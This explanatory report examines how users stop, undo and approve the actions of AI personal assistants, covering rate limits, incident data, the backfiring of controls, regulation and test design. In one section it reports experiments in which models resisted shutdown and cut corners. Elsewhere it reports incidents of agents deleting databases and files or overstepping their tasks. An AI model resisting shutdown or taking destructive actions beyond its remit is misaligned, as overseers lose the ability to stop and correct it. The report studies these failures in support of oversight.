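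Taking *k* as zero, several changes would reduce the damage:

| Change | Emails deleted |
|---|---|
| No change | 160 |
| The owner notices immediately | 120 |
| The owner can reach a working stop in 5 seconds | 50 |
| The program allows one deletion every 5 seconds | 16 |
| The program holds each deletion for 30 seconds | 100 |
| The program holds each deletion for 10 minutes | 0 |

A holding period delays the effect of the assistant's requests. With a 30-second hold, the deletions requested in the first 50 seconds have gone through by the time the owner stops the assistant, while with a 10-minute hold none have. But this works only if stopping the assistant also cancels the deletions on hold. If it only prevents new requests, all 160 emails will still be deleted within ten minutes.

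Both measures have drawbacks. An owner who really wants to clear 1,000 emails would wait about 83 minutes with the rate limit, compared with about 8 without it. A holding period doesn't slow the assistant's work, but it could lose the owner the last seat on a flight.

A rate limit also has to count emails rather than commands. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot searched for up to 20 emails. If each command could delete 20, a limit of one command every five seconds would still let the assistant delete 320 emails in 80 seconds.

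A rate limit doesn't help when the first action causes the harm, as with a single $900 payment. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent used an access key that was issued for managing web domains but also allowed deletion. Nobody could be expected to react in nine seconds, so protection had to come from a key with fewer permissions, an approval step or a delay.

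Software can react faster than a person. Perez cites an experiment by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a simple monitor flagged 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At two steps a second, that is less than two seconds' warning, which is too short for a person to act on but long enough for a program to stop the agent automatically.

OpenAI still relies partly on people to stop its own agents. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor alerts staff to apparently dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In that time, an assistant deleting two emails a second could delete 3,600. The company wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems.

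The 60 seconds in the example may be optimistic for someone who has never used the stop. Perez recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign worked, but the first shows that people may not use a visible stop even when the danger is obvious.

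### Late and failed stops in reported incidents

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases by how the interaction between person and agent broke down. They also separated incidents in which a person took part at each step from those in which the agent led. Four of their 12 categories concern stopping or repair, and an incident can belong to more than one category.

| Failure | Person involved at each step (453 incidents) | Agent took the lead (242 incidents) |
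|---|---|---|
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Nobody had time to stop the action before it took effect | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected couldn't undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |

Lack of time appears in 22% of the incidents in the right-hand column and about 1% of those in the left. Failed attempts to stop the agent are similarly common in both, at 7% and 6%. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these counts as rates in ordinary use, because the databases contain only what people reported. Still, we would expect this pattern, because an agent that completes more steps between contacts with its user leaves less time to intervene.

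The OpenClaw case is one of the 17 failed stops in the right-hand column. In another, a telecommunications company's agent kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the conversation. A German man's Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 am while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and police had to go into his flat and unplug it.

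Perez used two language models to help classify 1,213 AI incidents, and found that no stop of any kind was used in 972 of them. In 340 of those, someone could have used an existing stop. He counts court orders and product withdrawals as stops, so most of these cases provide little evidence about stop buttons. Of the 35 cases in which nobody could have stopped an autonomous system, 30 lacked a technical means of stopping it, but only six of those 30 involved software agents.

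### Which agents document a way to stop

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others worked autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the agent from use.

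Stopping a task is also different from correcting it partway through. A traveller who notices the wrong dates would want to change them without abandoning the rest of the trip. With two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, users couldn't easily step in until the agent had finished.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the controls, so they could have missed large differences in how quickly and completely the 20 agents stop. The Index also predates Muse and dots. An ordinary stop may leave scheduled and background tasks in place, and many products in Kochar and colleagues' audit had no separate control for those tasks.

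### Models that resist being shut down

So far, the assistant has failed to stop because a message didn't get through or came too late. A model might also resist being stopped. Perez summarises the theoretical argument that a system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays on. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have several goals, and one of them, such as respecting what people want, could favour shutting down. The robot in the off-switch game was of that kind.

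Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they notified each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

That result depended heavily on the instructions. When the user's message told models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Saying that this instruction took priority over all others lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%. Perez emphasises that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown appeared in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and normally outranks the user's messages.

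Perez concludes that instructions alone can't guarantee that a model will stop. Thorstad thinks the experiment is weak evidence that a model would resist shutdown when the consequences were catastrophic. It was a single study of one task that involved no serious harm, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. He also cites Google DeepMind researchers who eliminated the resistance in three models, either by explaining how to let the shutdown happen or by telling the models why they were being shut down.

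Thorstad's argument is persuasive about catastrophes, but a home user needs a different standard. A stop button that failed once in every 50 emergencies would be a bad one, even if the model had only misunderstood its instructions. Such failures are a reason to keep the model out of the stopping process.

Resistance seems less common in less contrived settings. Perez cites a test with realistic, harmless scenarios in which models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time and cut corners to save effort 26% of the time. Among the 1,213 real incidents, he found two examples of resistance: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept raising the same political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is clear evidence of a system trying to keep itself running.

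The rates for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 are very weak evidence about the model behind a current assistant, because models in experiments often suspect they are being tested and these three are now more than a year old. A lost instruction and an unrecognised command would be enough to explain Yue's case without resistance.

### Which actions can be undone

Stopping quickly matters less when the user can undo what has already happened. If the owner in the earlier example can restore 95% of the 160 deleted emails, only eight are lost. Without any way to restore emails, the program would have to limit deletions to one every ten seconds to keep the loss to eight.

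The assistant's common actions fall into a rough order, from the easiest to reverse to the hardest:

| Action | How the user can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a message | Delete the draft | Usually nothing |
| Archive an email | Move it back to the inbox | A deadline missed while it was out of sight |
| Delete an email or file | Restore it from the trash or a backup | Permanent loss if neither has a copy |
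| Pay for something | Cancel or ask for a refund | Fees, or the full cost if the seller refuses |
| Send an email | Cancel it during a sending delay, if there is one | Whatever the recipient has read |
| Disclose private information | Change a password or replace a card number | Facts that can't be changed, such as a diagnosis |

The order varies with the details, since a refundable hotel booking is easier to reverse than a permanent deletion. Wang and colleagues explain that an action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever the reversal needs. In one of their cases, a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear a project's cache, and it deleted an entire section of the drive with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files mostly failed.

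Yue's loss may not have been permanent. Wang and colleagues describe the deletions as irreversible, but the agent wrote in its notes about trashing emails, and Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days. Even if the emails were recoverable, she would have had to separate the ones she wanted from those she had been happy to delete.

Some of an assistant's actions affect people who can't undo them. An agent testing what it could do in a booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to reverse this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

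There is little public data on how often users try to undo an assistant's actions or how often they succeed. The 42 incidents in which repair failed can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because successful repairs seldom become news. Perez cites a 2025 survey by Su and colleagues, which found that many agents in use lacked rollback, the ability to return a system to an earlier state. An evaluator can't assume that an "undo" button can reverse everything the assistant does.

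Users and companies can often make an assistant's actions easier to undo by changing its permissions. For example, if the assistant can move emails to the trash but can't empty it, its owner has time to recover them. Letting it book only refundable rooms gives a traveller time to notice a wrong date.

Extra time to cancel is worth paying for only if someone uses it to check the booking. Suppose a non-refundable room costs $300, a refundable one costs $20 more, and 10% of bookings are for the wrong week. If the traveller always notices the mistake before the cancellation deadline, the refundable room avoids an average loss of $30 per booking, which is more than the extra $20. If the traveller notices only half the time, it avoids an average loss of $15 and isn't worth the extra $20.

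## Checking for harm caused by the controls themselves

Users may check an assistant's work less carefully because they can override it, just as a traveller may check the dates less carefully when booking a refundable room. The control then causes some of the mistakes it is meant to correct. Users can also do harm by refusing an action that was right or turning off a protection that other people relied on. When something goes wrong, a company can point out that the user approved the action.

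### Sharing more because a control exists

The best-known evidence that controls can backfire comes from *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013). The paper begins with seat belts, which save fewer lives than the technology alone would suggest. It cites contested research suggesting that people drive more recklessly when wearing them, and that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose as a result. Brandimarte and colleagues suspected that privacy controls might have a similar effect.

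In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions for what they believed was a new campus networking site. The researchers told one group that the site would publish every profile, and the other that it would publish a random half. The second group faced less risk of exposure but had less control over whether their answers appeared. They answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

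Another of their experiments is more relevant to assistants, because publishing profiles at random isn't much like removing a privacy setting. They asked 134 people ten questions about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. Some participants read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others could answer and then choose whether to allow publication by ticking a box, either one for all their answers or one for each question. All the participants given a single box ticked it. The boxes raised the share of questions that people both answered and agreed to publish by roughly 24 to 36 percentage points, with the largest rise among those who had a box for each question.

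One group could also tick boxes to publish their gender, age and country of birth. Everyone in that group ticked all three, although these details make it much easier to identify someone.

Brandimarte and colleagues explain this by separating control over releasing information from control over what others do with it. People focus on the first and forget that they lack the second. A traveller can use a memory page to delete a mention of an illness from the assistant's notes, but can't remove it from an email the assistant has already sent.

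Whether a control of this kind leaves people worse off depends on how well it protects them and how much more they share. Suppose it prevents a fraction *p* of the leaks that would otherwise occur, and people respond by sharing *k* times as many sensitive facts. The expected number of leaks is then multiplied by

k(1 − p)

In the first experiment, the group with more control answered about 31% more of the intrusive questions (80.8 / 61.5). If a control led people to share 31% more with an assistant, it would have to prevent about 24% of leaks to keep the total from rising. This calculation leaves out the benefits of sharing, such as a hotel that suits the traveller's illness. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for how much their participants should have revealed.

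### Evidence from chatbots and smart speakers

These experiments are more than a decade old and used students and web surveys. The closest studies of AI systems only partly repeat them. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group couldn't edit their answers. The other two groups knew in advance that they could, and one of them also had software that highlighted identifying details and suggested vaguer replacements.

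People who edited without help sometimes added new personal information. Those who saw the suggestions removed significantly more identifying details, and their answers remained about as relevant and clear. All three groups reported a similar sense of control over their privacy, so feeling in control was a poor indicator of how well they were protected.

One disabled adult Taheri and colleagues interviewed said that with more control, they "might be more willing to divulge more personal information". Another said more control would help only if they could already trust the AI with the information, so controls don't reassure everyone.

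Users' experience may also matter. *Will Deleting History Make Alexa More Trustworthy?* (Cho, Sundar and colleagues, 2020) studied 90 people using Amazon's voice assistant. According to Penn State, participants asked it health questions, and a random half could first customise their privacy settings. The settings increased trust among regular users but had adverse effects on power users. Users aren't necessarily wrong to trust the assistant more, since a setting that works justifies some trust.

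There is also reason to doubt that controls lead people to share more by easing their worries. When Masur and Ranzini repeated three influential studies of social networks, people with greater privacy concerns disclosed more, rather than less as expected. This makes Brandimarte and colleagues' explanation less certain, but it doesn't refute their experiments, which changed people's control directly.

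### Settings that please without working

Some controls can reassure people without doing anything. In *The illusion of control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people settings for a social media feed, some of which worked at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had a setting, whether or not the setting worked.

A later study by an overlapping team, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 Americans browsed a Twitter feed for a minute with a working slider for choosing more or less popular posts, a fake slider, or no slider. In the original study, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, but in the new one the largest gap between any two groups was about 0.13 points.

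About 30% of the people who had a slider used it. Among people with the fake slider, Hsu and colleagues estimated that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. They found no sign that having an unused setting on the screen made people feel more in control.

*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* casts further doubt on a strong effect. Across 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted unless it actually improved their chances. So a button that does nothing won't necessarily fool an assistant's users.

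A working control can still mislead people about how much it covers. Hsu and colleagues cite a Facebook setting that appeared to let users share data only with friends, though Facebook also shared it with apps those friends used. Facebook later agreed to a $5 billion settlement.

Most of these studies measured satisfaction or trust. Yan measured both protection and how much control participants felt they had. Felt control did not differ reliably among the three permission designs, even though participants with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Each design had only 34 to 44 participants, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. But high ratings for control weren't evidence of strong protection, since 33 of the 35 participants with standing rules approved at least one unrequested action.

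Controls can also make people feel more in control while protecting them better. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested agents whose freedom to act depended on the risk involved. This design increased people's sense of control and made them better at spotting private information the agent was about to leak. A company that reports only how confident its users feel hasn't shown whether its controls protect them.

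### Overruling an assistant that was right

A user who pays attention may still make the wrong decision. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

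Hoffman, Kahn and Li found a similar problem among real managers in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of companies that had introduced a test to help select staff for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with employees who left sooner. Some managers may have had useful information that the test didn't capture, but on average their exceptions didn't improve the results.

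*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

As an assistant improves, more of a user's refusals will be mistakes unless the user also becomes more discerning. In Yan's study, people who saw every request refused about 60% of the overreach and 6% of the necessary actions. If those rates stayed fixed, the results would be:

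| Share of the assistant's actions that are bad | Share of refusals that are mistaken | How many times larger the loss from a bad action must be than the gain from a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 91% | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 99% | About 100 |

The last column gives the point at which the refusals do as much good as harm, ignoring the effort of reading requests. With a very reliable assistant, nearly every refusal is a mistake, so refusals do more good than harm only where a bad action would be very damaging.

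Overruling a correct warning can harm the user far more than refusing a good action. Suppose the assistant warns that a hotel site is probably fake, but the traveller likes the price and tells it to pay anyway. The traveller could lose the money and give a thief their card number. A mistaken correction can also do harm, for example if a traveller misremembers the conference dates and changes a correct booking.

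In most of these experiments, though, the task had a right answer that the researchers knew. A personal assistant also has to guess what its user wants, and a traveller who refuses an early flight because they hate them hasn't made a mistake. An assistant that performs well on average can also be wrong in a particular case.

Removing the override might also stop people from using a system that would help them. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. They made better forecasts as a result, because they would otherwise have relied on their own judgement. An override that users sometimes misuse can therefore do more good than harm if it makes them more willing to accept the assistant's help the rest of the time.

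### Removing protections for convenience

In *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy controls for agents that browse the web, many participants willingly gave the agent sensitive information to finish a task. They often ignored or misunderstood technical notices, such as those containing code or web addresses. Yet participants said having the controls made them trust the agent more.

Programmers who use coding agents often turn off approval requests altogether. Users of everyday assistants may well do the same once they tire of answering them.

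Much of the harm from removing a protection can fall on people who had no say in it. Some of Yan's participants let the assistant read private messages it didn't need for any task. The people who wrote those messages can't set permissions on the recipient's assistant. Neither can a conference organiser whose phone number is in the traveller's contacts, or a stranger whom an agent removes from a waiting list.

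A user who considers only their own interests will therefore remove some protections that are worth keeping. Let B be what the user gains by turning a protection off, h the extra expected harm to the user, and t the extra expected harm to everyone else. A selfish user turns it off whenever

B > h

but for everyone taken together, turning it off is worthwhile only if

B > h + t

Suppose that skipping confirmation for emails saves a traveller $20 worth of time a year, but causes $12 of expected harm to the traveller and $30 to the people they write to. The traveller comes out $8 ahead, while those people lose $30. Most people care somewhat about their friends and colleagues, so they would give some weight to that loss, but they may not know that a safeguard they find annoying also protects someone else.

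### The case for letting adults choose

Adults regularly take risks with their own money and privacy, and they know better than a software company how much their time is worth. Someone who finds every click painful has more reason than most to turn confirmations off. A company may also describe as a safety measure a restriction that mainly keeps people using its own services. If a mainstream assistant is too restrictive, some users will switch to one with fewer protections.

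People also say they want the final decision. Xu, Tamò-Larrieux and Rossi (2025), in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy*, ran focus groups with 26 potential users of an assistant that would make privacy decisions for them. The participants, recruited through a Dutch law faculty, wanted to be able to delete their data with a kill switch, change default settings and override the assistant's decisions. A group this small and specific can't represent everyone, and wanting a control doesn't show that people would use it well, but a company needs a good reason to refuse these controls.

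This argument is strongest when the harm falls on the user. If a traveller wants the assistant to buy non-refundable tickets without asking, and understands that a mistake could cost $300, it's hard to see why the company should forbid it. The argument is much weaker for a setting that lets the assistant send the traveller's contact list to any website that requests it. Even John Stuart Mill, who championed individual liberty, accepted that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others.

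An assistant's extra speed and the risk of attack justify some limits that we wouldn't put on people. Hidden text on a web page can make an assistant with its safeguards off send hundreds of people's details to a stranger before its owner notices. A defender of free choice can reply that the traveller could email those contacts to a stranger by hand, and nobody thinks email programs should prevent it, but someone who does that has at least decided to do it.

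Almost everything an assistant does affects someone else a little, so if users could never remove a protection that covers third parties, they would have hardly any choice. The limit has to depend on how severe and how reversible the harm to others would be. An unwanted email to the organiser is a nuisance, but publishing a colleague's diagnosis could get that colleague fired. OpenAI and Anthropic already impose a few such limits, including the one that stops a dot from messaging anyone during unprompted research. Users have to trust the company to choose limits that protect other people and not just its business.

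### Blaming the person who clicked "Approve"

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person operating an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She argues that public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors more than the design of the systems they had to work with.

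An approval request could put a traveller in the same position. If the assistant books the wrong week and the traveller clicks "Approve" on a screen that shows only the hotel's name and price, the log will record an informed decision. The company can cite that record when the traveller asks for a refund.

Users may blame themselves without any encouragement. In the feed study, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often took responsibility when a setting didn't do what they expected, even when the setting worked at random. People who think a failure was their fault are less likely to report it, so the company may never learn that the control is broken.

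Brandimarte and colleagues describe "control" as a code word that lawmakers use when proposing privacy protections and that companies use to deflect criticism of privacy risks. Their example is Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who promoted privacy settings as a way for people to feel more confident about sharing.

Shifting blame can make the assistant itself more dangerous, because a company that doesn't pay for mistakes has less reason to prevent them. For example, a better date check might cost a company $2 million a year and prevent $5 million of losses. The check is worth building if the company has to cover 80% of those losses, because it then saves the company $4 million. But if the approval button lets the company pass most of the losses to users and cover only 20%, the check saves it $1 million and isn't worth building.

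*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and finds two problems. People mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them. Requiring it anyway legitimises the use of flawed or controversial algorithms, because having a person in charge makes them seem acceptable. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency went ahead.

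Green was writing about decisions officials make about other people, such as whether someone stays in jail before trial. A traveller chooses to use an assistant and can stop, so the need for public justification is weaker when the traveller bears the risk. But Green's concern about legitimacy still applies fairly well. If a regulator accepts an approval button as proof that an assistant is safe to connect to a bank account, the company can sell an unreliable assistant with official approval, and the main protection will be people who rarely catch its mistakes.

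This doesn't mean users should lose their veto. Without it, only the company that built the assistant could stop a bad purchase before it happens, and that company may earn money from the purchase. Users' refusals can also reveal problems the company has missed or would rather not look for. Green criticizes treating human oversight as a sufficient safeguard, but an insufficient control can still prevent some harm.

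A contract or law could also let users veto any action but make the company pay for mistakes that users couldn't reasonably have noticed. This would give the company a reason to improve both the assistant and the approval screen. But someone would have to decide which mistakes users should have noticed, and full compensation might make some users careless. Link's guarantee of returns on eligible purchases made through Muse is a limited step in this direction, because a user who approves a purchase by mistake may be able to return it.

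## Setting a standard and testing an assistant against it

Laws and the rules companies publish mostly describe which controls an assistant should have. A useful standard also needs a test of whether those controls reduce harm in real use.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. It does not apply to other systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, and each ability suggests something to measure.

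| What overseers must be able to do | What an evaluator could measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions | How many planted mistakes people notice |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Whether people still notice mistakes after weeks of good results |
| Interpret the output correctly | Whether people can describe what they have just approved |
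| Disregard, override or reverse the output | How many good and bad actions people refuse, and how much they can undo |
| Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure | How long the stop takes and what gets through |

Article 14 sets no minimum rate for noticing mistakes and no time limit for a stop. It does require the system to halt "in a safe state", and a traveller left with a flight but no hotel could argue that the system had not done so.

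Human oversight is only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the others, which include risk management, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity. So a company can't comply just by adding an approval button to an unreliable system.

Most personal assistants probably fall outside the high-risk category. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, AI is high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent safety assessment under other EU laws, if it is a safety component in such a product, or if it has one of a list of sensitive uses. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the areas on that list as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy, so booking hotels and answering mail aren't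 included.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose the company intends for it. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, most smart-home appliances will also fall outside the high-risk category, because they exist for convenience and their failure would cause discomfort or higher bills. A travel assistant is fairly similar, though its failures can cost more.

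The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. For example, an assistant that its maker promotes for sorting job applications could count as high-risk. Read literally, the draft might cover several of today's assistants, but it isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

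Having a person approve each decision doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk category either. Mondaq reports that the Commission requires human involvement in high-risk systems but doesn't consider it when deciding whether a system is high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

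### Rules aimed at consumer products

China's measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply directly to some consumer assistants. Article 19 requires a convenient way for users to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Latham & Watkins links the measures to the growth of companion apps and the risk of emotional dependency. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the final version excludes productivity tools, so an assistant that only books travel is probably exempt.

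A separate Chinese policy framework covers agents in general. According to Geopolitechs, it proposes to distinguish actions that people must always control, actions that they may authorise an agent to take, and actions that an agent may take by itself. Users would keep the right to know what the agent is doing and to make the final decision. Sinocism's translation also includes a plan to develop tools that detect, block and recover from an agent's violations, so the framework doesn't rely only on users.

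US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate consumer agents. The bill would require agents to follow users' instructions and expectations, avoid self-dealing, and keep auditable records in real time. Users couldn't waive these duties, even by choosing a permissive setting, but they could withdraw the authority they had given an agent.

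The bill is still before a Senate committee, and it doesn't settle who pays for a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that costs much more than they expected.

Voluntary standards for user controls have a poor record. Kochar and colleagues describe Do Not Track, a browser signal that let people ask websites not to track them. It depended on self-regulation and failed. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, has legal force in California, and the attorneys general of three states have brought enforcement actions over it. Compliance is improving slowly.

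### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown. For longer tasks, the model should stay within a scope agreed with the user, covering things like side effects and when to check in. The scope should include a shutdown timer or another mechanism that ends the work by default. Users can change many defaults, but they can't override OpenAI's highest-level rules.

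Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model not to undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down, although it may disagree openly. This passage is mainly about Anthropic's oversight of its models, and much less about a traveller who wants to stop a booking. Users can adjust some of Claude's behaviour within limits set by Anthropic and by the company whose product they are using. Claude should also examine requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be careful, which means more scrutiny for permissive overrides than for restricting ones.

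These documents are evidence of what the companies are aiming for, but a stop button shouldn't depend on the model following them.

### Regulating the interface

Feng and colleagues propose that governments regulate the interface by requiring features such as an editable memory. They mainly argue that requiring a display or button forces companies to change the underlying system. For example, to show users whether the sandbox is intact, a company first has to develop a way to check.

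Companies have commercial reasons to offer many of these features, because people find them useful. Feng and colleagues want to regulate the features anyway, since a company might remove one for convenience, under market pressure or after an experiment on its users. They would start with the features that companies have the least reason to offer, such as the report on the sandbox. They also want to stop companies from putting memory controls deep in a menu.

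A company can install a required button that does little good. Feng and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They warn that an agent might nudge users towards approving its requests, and that a poor measure of the sandbox's condition could mislead people. They recommend testing interface rules on users for unintended effects, and preparing government institutes and outside evaluators to check that each feature behaves as expected. For a personal assistant, those checks would have to include its users.

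### Choosing what to test

The evaluator first lists everything the assistant can do, with the likely loss from a mistake and the share of that loss that nobody can recover. The loss should include harm to other people. These figures are made up:

| Action | Loss from a mistake | Share not recoverable | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a calendar entry | $20 | 5% | $1 |
| Book a refundable room | $300 | 10% | $30 |
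| Book a non-refundable room | $300 | 100% | $300 |
| Email the organiser about a colleague's illness | $3,000 | 100% | $3,000 |

With a limited budget, it makes sense to start with the email and the non-refundable room. Frequency matters too, because a $30 loss every week costs more in a year than a single $300 loss.

The evaluator also needs to decide in advance what result counts as a pass. Otherwise it's too easy to find reasons to call a detection rate of 45% acceptable.

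### Planting mistakes and overreach

The evaluator should next give people realistic tasks and plant problems in some of them. The 23 kinds of failure that Mittal and colleagues found are a good source of problems. For the conference trip, the assistant could book the wrong week, skip the cancellation terms, buy a lounge pass, give the hotel a passport number it doesn't need, or report a reply as sent when it wasn't. The evaluator should include failures that people expect to have trouble noticing, since users also rated those as more serious.

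Overreach needs to be scored separately from task success, because an assistant can exceed its authority and still complete the task. A test that checks only whether the traveller got a suitable hotel would miss the lounge pass. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted delegating a task when the agent exceeded its authority, even though they rated the final result as successful.

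The planted problem also has to look like a real one. If the evaluator changes the hotel dates on the approval screen but leaves the original explanation in place, the two may contradict each other, which makes the problem easier to catch than a real one. The explanation should support the wrong dates, as an assistant's own explanation probably would.

Participants shouldn't have to answer "Is this correct?" after every task, and most tasks should contain no mistakes. Letting participants keep what's left of a small budget gives them a reason to care about the outcome. The tests should use dummy accounts, so that the assistant doesn't email a real organiser when a participant misses a mistake.

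Finally, some participants, chosen at random, should use the same assistant without the control. If people with approval requests lose an average of $40 to planted mistakes and people without them lose $55, the requests have reduced losses by 27%. This comparison also accounts for any carelessness that the requests cause, which a detection rate alone doesn't measure.

### Counting catches and wrongful refusals

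The evaluator needs to measure both the share of bad actions that people stop and the share of good actions that they refuse. Overall accuracy can't replace these two rates, because if 5% of actions are bad, a person who approves everything is still right 95% of the time.

The number of trials needed to estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

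For a detection rate of 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives

3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01 ≈ 93

If 56 of 93 people catch the wrong hotel dates, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, a margin of 10 points either way. Halving that margin to 5 points takes about 369 people. Comparing two designs is harder than measuring one, because both estimates are uncertain. With 93 people using each design, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, so a design with a catch rate 10 points higher may not be better.

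The 93 trials have to be independent, which in practice means one per person. Several trials by one person count for less, since a careful person tends to catch most mistakes and a careless one tends to miss most. If each person does *k* trials and the correlation between results from the same person is ρ, the equivalent number of independent trials is

total trials / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose 31 people do three trials each, with a correlation of 0.3 between trials by the same person. Their 93 trials give as much information as 93 / 1.6 ≈ 58 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to nearly 13 points. Restoring the 10-point margin would take about 50 people. Having one person do all 93 trials would give a precise estimate for that person but hardly any information about other users.

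These numbers also apply to one kind of mistake at a time. An average over mistakes involving wrong dates, lounge passes and passport numbers depends heavily on how many of each the evaluator plants. It's better to run 93 trials of one dangerous mistake than 20 trials each of several assorted ones.

Wrongful refusals are rarer, so they take more trials to measure usefully. If people refuse 6% of good actions, 93 trials give a margin of error of nearly 5 points, which is almost as large as the rate. A margin of 2 points takes about 540 trials. That number is easier to reach because each participant sees many good actions, although the correction for repeated trials still applies.

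### Timing the stop

A stop test has to measure how long an ordinary user takes to find and use the stop, and what the assistant still does afterwards. The evaluator should measure the time from when the bad action appears to when the last effect goes through, and check for unfinished bookings. The slowest stops matter more than the average, which can be far from any actual stop time. If 19 stops take two seconds and one takes ten minutes, the average is about 32 seconds.

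Suppose that all 60 attempts succeed. This doesn't prove that the stop always works. If it failed 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 attempts would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

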